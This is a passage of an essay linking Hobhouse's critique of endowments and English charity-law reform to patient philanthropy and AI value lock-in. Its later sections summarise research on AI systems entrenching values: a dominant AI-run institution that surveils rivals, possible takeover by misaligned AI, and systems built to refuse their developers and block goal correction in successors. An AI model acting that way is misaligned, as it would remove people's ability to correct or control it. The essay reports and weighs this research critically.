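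Sir Charles Trevelyan, a retired civil servant, was writing about the problem by 1870, and a royal commission reported on it in 1880. James Bryce, a Liberal MP, then spent three years getting a bill through Parliament. The Charity Commission, with two extra members, separated the church funds from the secular ones and put much of the secular money into parks and technical colleges. People from other parts of London could now benefit from gifts made to a single parish.

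Bryce wrote that Hobhouse gave him "invaluable help" by suggesting what the bill should contain and revising the drafts. Bryce was paying tribute to a dead friend, but he had been in charge of the bill and knew who had worked on it. Hobhouse therefore helped shape the Act, although others had started the campaign for it.

### Married women's property and settled land

Hobhouse also had some documented influence on the law of married women's property. He argued in an address at Birmingham in October 1868 that marriage settlements left one law for the rich and another for the poor. A poor woman's husband could take her savings, furniture and clothes. Hobhouse wanted every wife to own her property outright unless she had agreed otherwise, as wives already did in most American states.

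Supporters of a reform bill reprinted the address for the parliamentary committee considering the bill. The resulting Act of 1870 did little more than let a wife keep her earnings. Parliament gave wives ownership of all their property in 1882 and removed most of the remaining limits on their power to make contracts and wills in 1893. Hobhouse and Hammond give the address "a considerable place" in this history. The address clearly reached the people drafting the first Act, but Mill had called for equal rights for wives nearly ten years earlier, and the main changes came long after 1868.

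There is better evidence that Hobhouse agreed with the Settled Land Act 1882 than that he influenced it. He had devoted one of his addresses to the transfer of land, but Cairns, his opponent over Emanuel Hospital, carried the Act through Parliament.

The Act let the person holding an estate for life sell or lease the land, regardless of the settlement's terms. In the earlier example, Henry could now sell a farm that his father had meant to stay in the family. The price went to the trustees or into court, and Henry received the income from it for life, as he had received the rents. His son's rights then applied to the money instead of the land. The Act met only part of Hobhouse's objection, because it brought land back onto the market but left the family's wealth tied up.

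### Changing a charity's purpose today

Outside the schools and the City parishes, changing a charity's purpose still depended on cy-près. The judges relaxed the doctrine in 1881 in a case about the Campden charities in Kensington, whose income had grown from £10 a year to £3,600. A lower court had refused to let the Charity Commission spend half of it on education, because part of the money was meant for apprenticing poor boys and apprenticeship was neither harmful nor illegal. Sir George Jessel, Master of the Rolls, allowed the Commission's scheme. He said a court could act when it was "no longer possible beneficially to apply the property" as the founder had directed.

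Jessel read Hobhouse's first lecture and wrote to him in April 1868 that the subject was by no means new to him and that he would go much further than a Charity Commissioner could properly suggest. The two men agreed, but nothing in the letter suggests that Hobhouse had changed Jessel's mind. In any case, the courts drew back in 1910, when another Master of the Rolls insisted that a change had to be really necessary.

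Parliament settled the matter in the Charities Act 1960, which allows a charity's purpose to change if other bodies already provide for it adequately, if it has become useless or harmful, or if it is no longer a suitable and effective way to use the money. Small charities with similar purposes can also combine their funds. Sir John Romilly's refusal in 1859 to modernise a useless trust is therefore no longer good law. The grounds resemble Cranworth's four cases from more than a century earlier.

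The Charities Act 2011 restates these grounds. It requires the court or the Charity Commission to consider the spirit of the original gift and present social and economic conditions. A new purpose should be useful today and, if possible, close to the old one. Under the Charities Act 2022, the trustees of an unincorporated charity can change its purposes by resolution, but they need the Commission's consent, and the Commission must consider much the same factors.

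Present law would not have wholly satisfied Hobhouse or Mill. Both wanted the founder's authority to end after a certain time, and the law sets no such limit. A purpose that still works can last for ever. When one stops working, the founder's general aim still counts, even after several centuries.

The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 does set a time limit for private trusts. As Wilde explains, a new interest in the property must generally arise within 125 years. Someone who sets up a family trust in 2026 can therefore control who receives the property until 2151, without having to measure the period by the lifetimes of a chosen group of healthy babies.

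The same Act limits how long a charity can save its income. Suppose a founder leaves £1 million to a hospital charity and tells the trustees to reinvest the income for two hundred years. The instruction normally binds them for only 21 years, after which the income must go to the charity's work. A founder can instead choose a period that ends with his own death, and a court or the Charity Commission can authorise a longer one. Parliament removed the equivalent limit for new private trusts, so on this point the law is now stricter for charities.

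### Perpetual family trusts in the United States

American law has moved the other way on private wealth. The law professor Adam Hirsch, writing in Jotwell in July 2025, reports that most states have abolished the rule against perpetuities or weakened it so much that a trust can last for practically any length of time. In those states a parent can leave money in trust for all their descendants, with no date by which somebody must own it outright. Unlike an English strict settlement, which a living heir had to renew in each generation, such a trust continues without anyone's agreement.

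Hirsch connects this change to a second one in American law. Courts used to enforce the conditions of a private trust strictly, however old they were, and can now alter them when circumstances change. He thinks people would no more tolerate perpetual trusts with outdated conditions than charities with outdated purposes. The power to alter conditions answers part of Hobhouse's case, because a judge can remove a rule that no longer makes sense. But the descendants may still never be free to spend the capital or give it away as they choose.

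## Long-lived funds and AI value lock-in

### Who cites Hobhouse today

Writers on private foundations and trust law still cite Hobhouse. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Should Foundations Exist in Perpetuity?*, Heather Higgins opens her case for limiting foundations' lifespans by quoting Hobhouse's complaint in *The Dead Hand* that the English have "committed a vast power to fortuitous and irresponsible hands". She also quotes Julius Rosenwald, who built up Sears, Roebuck and arranged for his foundation to close after his death.

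Hobhouse objected that trustees had to obey dead founders. Higgins wants much the same remedy for nearly the opposite reason, which is that trustees stop obeying them. She imagines a donor who would have paid for condoms and who leaves money to help inner-city children. Later trustees could promote abstinence instead and stay within the stated purpose. She thinks a perpetual foundation will almost certainly drift in this way, and she largely blames donors who state their purposes vaguely.

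*A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* (Hirsch and Wang, 1992) mentions Hobhouse only in a footnote, for his complaint that the subject interested few people besides experts. Hirsch and Wang argue that lawyers have thought too much about how long the dead should keep control and too little about what they control. A will may dictate how people use a property, how trustees invest it or who receives it, and each kind of control has different drawbacks for society.

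Nobody writing about patient philanthropy or AI lock-in appears to have cited Hobhouse by name. The writers who have not cited him include the philosopher William MacAskill, the economists Philip Trammell and Robin Hanson, the essayist Gwern Branwen, the charity Founders Pledge and the research group Forethought. Trammell has called an old London charity a "dead hand charity", but the phrase was common before Hobhouse used it as a title. The similarities described below are therefore parallels, not evidence that Hobhouse influenced these writers.

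### Patient philanthropy

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for decades or centuries to give more later. Trammell made the case for it in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $17 million in 200 years. Later trustees will also know more, just as donors today know that bed nets prevent malaria and donors two centuries ago did not. Trammell adds that the present is unlikely to be the moment when money can do the most good. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) concluded that on standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

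He uses land to show how much influence patient investors can gain. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so the right to the land after those hundred years costs only about 10% of the full price. If patient investors kept making such deals, they could come to own a large share of the world's assets.

Founders Pledge put the idea into practice in 2021. According to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it set up a special trust within its British charity with $1 million from early supporters. The fund first invested in a global share index. It now has about $3.25 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Until an exceptional opportunity appears, its committee makes one small grant a year. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The fund will become an independent charity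 after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. A trust of this kind may also be subject to the English limit on how long a charity can save its income.

Hobhouse's complaint about detailed instructions hardly applies to this fund, because its committee can choose any good way of protecting future generations. In Hirsch and Wang's terms, the donors mainly control investment and leave the use of the money to living people, but they ask those people to keep most of it for those who come later.

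Benjamin Franklin tried something similar with more detailed rules. He left loan funds for married apprentices in Boston and Philadelphia and expected the cities to spend the accumulated money on public works after a hundred years. Higgins recounts that fewer apprentices were eligible over time, the funds grew less than Franklin had hoped, and the cities had already built the works he had in mind.

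Waiting also deprives people alive now of help. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, which would have to stop handing out nets and invest its money in an index fund for a century. A defender could reply that malaria charities already have enough money, but it is hard to see how anyone would determine how much is enough.

### Would such a fund survive?

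Gwern thinks the case for perpetual funds fails because organisations do not last. He starts from an estimate that 99% disappear each century. At that rate, the chance of lasting 12,000 years is 0.01^120, or 1 in 10^240. He also points to the waqfs, the perpetual charitable endowments of the Islamic world. There were many thousands, and few survive. He knows of no endowed institution from the Greco-Roman world that is still running.

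Trammell replies that these failures were not independent. If conquest or confiscation strikes a region with a probability of about 0.5% a year and destroys every endowment there, a single waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its founder had divided the money among a billion tiny waqfs, the same conquest or confiscation would have destroyed them all, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion.

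Gwern disagrees because the waqfs had separate managers and purposes, so all their failures still count as evidence. Trammell is right that a million deaths in one conquest are weaker evidence than a million separate deaths. But waqfs existed for centuries under several empires, so their record reflects more than a single misfortune. Trammell himself put the combined risk of losing the money or drifting from the original values at 0.5% a year. He based that figure on what he called a cursory look at long-lasting institutions.

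His other argument is that nobody knows the true risk, and that most of the expected value comes from the possibility that it is very low. The last row of the table illustrates this with invented odds of 99% that Gwern's figure is correct and 1% that the risk is only 0.1% a year.

| Assumed risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% per century | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 10^20 |
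| 0.5% per year | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99% chance of the first figure, 1% chance of 0.1% per year | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

A small doubt about Gwern's figure therefore matters little over one century but enormously over ten. It also changes the expected payout. If a fund that survives 200 years turns $1,000 into $17 million, the expected sum is about $1,700 on Gwern's figure and about $143,000 with the 1% doubt. The donor would still have a more than 99% chance of ending up with nothing, and nobody can establish from historical records that 1% is the right amount of doubt.

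Gwern suggests a 2% return may be more realistic once investors count the stock markets that war and revolution wiped out. At that rate, $1,000 grows to only about $52,000 in 200 years. He also cites the estate of Wellington R. Burt, whose trustees lost about three-quarters of its real value over almost a century, without any confiscation or scandal.

A successful fund might face more danger than a small one. The medieval Church owned perhaps a quarter of England before the Crown took much of its land. Trammell suggests that donors could keep many separate funds so that each is a less tempting target. That might deter a greedy official, but by his own reasoning about the waqfs, it would not protect the funds from a change in the law that affected all of them.

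Gwern also describes a dilemma Hobhouse would have recognised. If a charter is loose, the people running the organisation can take it over for their own ends, but if it is rigid, the organisation may stay faithful and become useless. He says this is much like the problem of specifying goals for a powerful AI. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that advanced AI might make institutions last far longer by keeping them faithful to their original values and making property more secure.

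### How AI could preserve values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed account of this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make value lock-in feasible, meaning that one set of values could govern the future with hardly any chance of change, but they do not argue that lock-in is likely.

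The process begins with a detailed record of the values. A written constitution leaves gaps, so an institution could instead store an entire AI system that gives fairly clear judgements on new cases, or perhaps a digital copy of a human mind. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, and if copies were kept in many places, the record would survive a local disaster.

AI systems would then do all the work the institution needs to survive. Human officials want things besides the founder's goals, such as status and safety, but designers could in principle build AI systems to pursue only the founder's goals and test them in thousands of simulated situations. This depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it. If nobody ever does, they expect that AI systems with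 unintended goals may take control.

Even well-designed systems might change as they learn, so the institution would check them against the original. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy with the original values, give it the relevant facts and ask for a judgement. It could also brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the case or take a majority vote. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that most of them would go wrong is about 0.03%. Voting would not protect against a flaw that the copies shared, just as having many waqfs in a region would not protect against a conquest that could destroy them all. A very cautious institution could ban any line of thought that might change its values, even if that meant ending philosophy.

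Finally, the institution would have to resist attack. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. It could then watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival or weapons of mass destruction. With energy sources that do not depend on sunlight, it could survive a disaster that darkened the sky. They think it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions, unless it met a more powerful alien civilisation.

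In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a longer paper, MacAskill compares the checking process to American constitutional law. Instead of asking the Supreme Court what the Constitution means, officials could "conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton" and treat their answers as final. MacAskill also says that death naturally limits any set of values, because new generations eventually replace old ones. AI systems need not die, and their designers could choose the preferences of each new generation. He thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that AI will begin to improve itself explosively within ten years.

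### Hanson's objections

Hanson had challenged an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that a thing can last indefinitely without keeping its values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change a great deal. Software does not age either, but it still "rots" as the systems around it change.

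Immortality also does not bring control of the world, since immortal beings could go on competing with one another. Hanson thought MacAskill's argument depended on a single AI improving so fast that it overpowered everyone else, which he considered unlikely.

The checking process answers part of the first objection. An old program may stop working on a new computer, but an exact copy stays the same, and an institution could keep going back to that copy. Hanson's objection about control is harder to answer. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a dominant institution might hold on to power, but they assume it already has power.

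To prevent lock-in, MacAskill wanted humanity to debate its values for a long time, possibly centuries, before making any irreversible choice, and he accepted that this would require some limits on competition between societies. Hanson replied that a central authority strong enough to impose those limits might itself lock in its values. MacAskill had noticed a related paradox, that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in later.

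### Guarantees passed from one AI system to the next

Some people might want limited lock-in for the sake of peace. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative ideas is to build AI systems that refuse to help with such an attack, even when their own government asks.

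AI systems also help build their successors, so a guarantee that covered one system could be missing from the next. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee.

They think this would be extremely difficult, because developers cannot yet make even one system refuse reliably. The risk of failure would also accumulate with each handover. A guarantee with a 99% chance of surviving each one would have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Finnveden and colleagues would avoid this by going back to the original system each time, but the original would then have to judge successors that might be far more capable than itself.

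Patell and Guest also warn that the mechanism could be dangerous if it works. Developers may need to change an AI system's goals to correct a mistake, and the mechanism is designed to make that harder. It can lock in a bad principle as effectively as respect for other countries' sovereignty.

### English endowments and AI lock-in compared

The comparison that follows does not come from Hobhouse or from the writers on AI discussed above. English reformers were able to loosen endowments for three main reasons:

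- founders could not answer questions that arose after their deaths
- trustees died and public opinion changed
- Parliament could overrule founders and trustees alike

A founder's silence left judges and commissioners room to interpret. In 1894 The Spectator noted how hard it was to know what a dead man would say about a current topic. It described undergraduates who had argued late into the night about whether the essayist Thomas Carlyle would have supported Gladstone's Home Rule bill. An AI that understood Carlyle well enough could have answered the question quickly.

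An AI interpreter would sometimes help. A donor who had specified oil lamps would probably have accepted electric ones, and the AI could tell the trustees so without a lawsuit. This would weaken the argument that founders are too ignorant of later conditions to govern them, and would largely satisfy Lechterman's test of judgement. But it would not justify the founder's authority over the living. An AI that understood Thomas Nash perfectly would know that he wanted the bells muffled to humiliate his wife, and would have the ringers continue. The lord of the manor of Barton might have learned all about the schools of 1869 and still refused to let most of the children write.

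Hobhouse trusted living givers more than dead ones because the living had to bear the consequences of their mistakes and listen to complaints. An AI restored to its original state before each decision would not remember earlier complaints, and it would lose nothing if the decision turned out badly.

Turnover among trustees might disappear altogether. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a regime that stores a perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A strict settlement could lapse if a living heir refused to renew it, and Patell and Guest's chain of guarantees would likewise fail if any system in it refused to renew it. People outside the institution would still be born and change their minds, unless those in power could also design the next generation's preferences.

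The power of Parliament matters most. If an AI ran an ordinary charity in a country with a working legislature, the legislature could change the charity's terms, however well the AI remembered its founder's wishes. The City of London had money, lawyers and a royal charter when it opposed the scheme for Emanuel Hospital, but it lost once the Commons voted in favour. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have no legislature above it. There would also be no legislature able to change the terms if a government used AI to enforce a constitution that later governments could not amend.

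International agreements could raise a similar problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI-enforced agreements that could continue indefinitely even if both sides came to regret them. Under ordinary contract law, two parties who both want to end an agreement can release each other.

Some lasting rules would restrict the living more than others. Finnveden and colleagues mention a requirement that future societies make their decisions democratically. This would prevent people from giving up democracy but leave them free to decide almost everything else. A rule that everyone must honour a particular religion would restrict them much more.

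The rules that AI companies now publish for their models are much easier to change. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced that OpenAI had reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. The company's managers are alive and can revise the document again when a rule works badly, although the models' users do not elect them.
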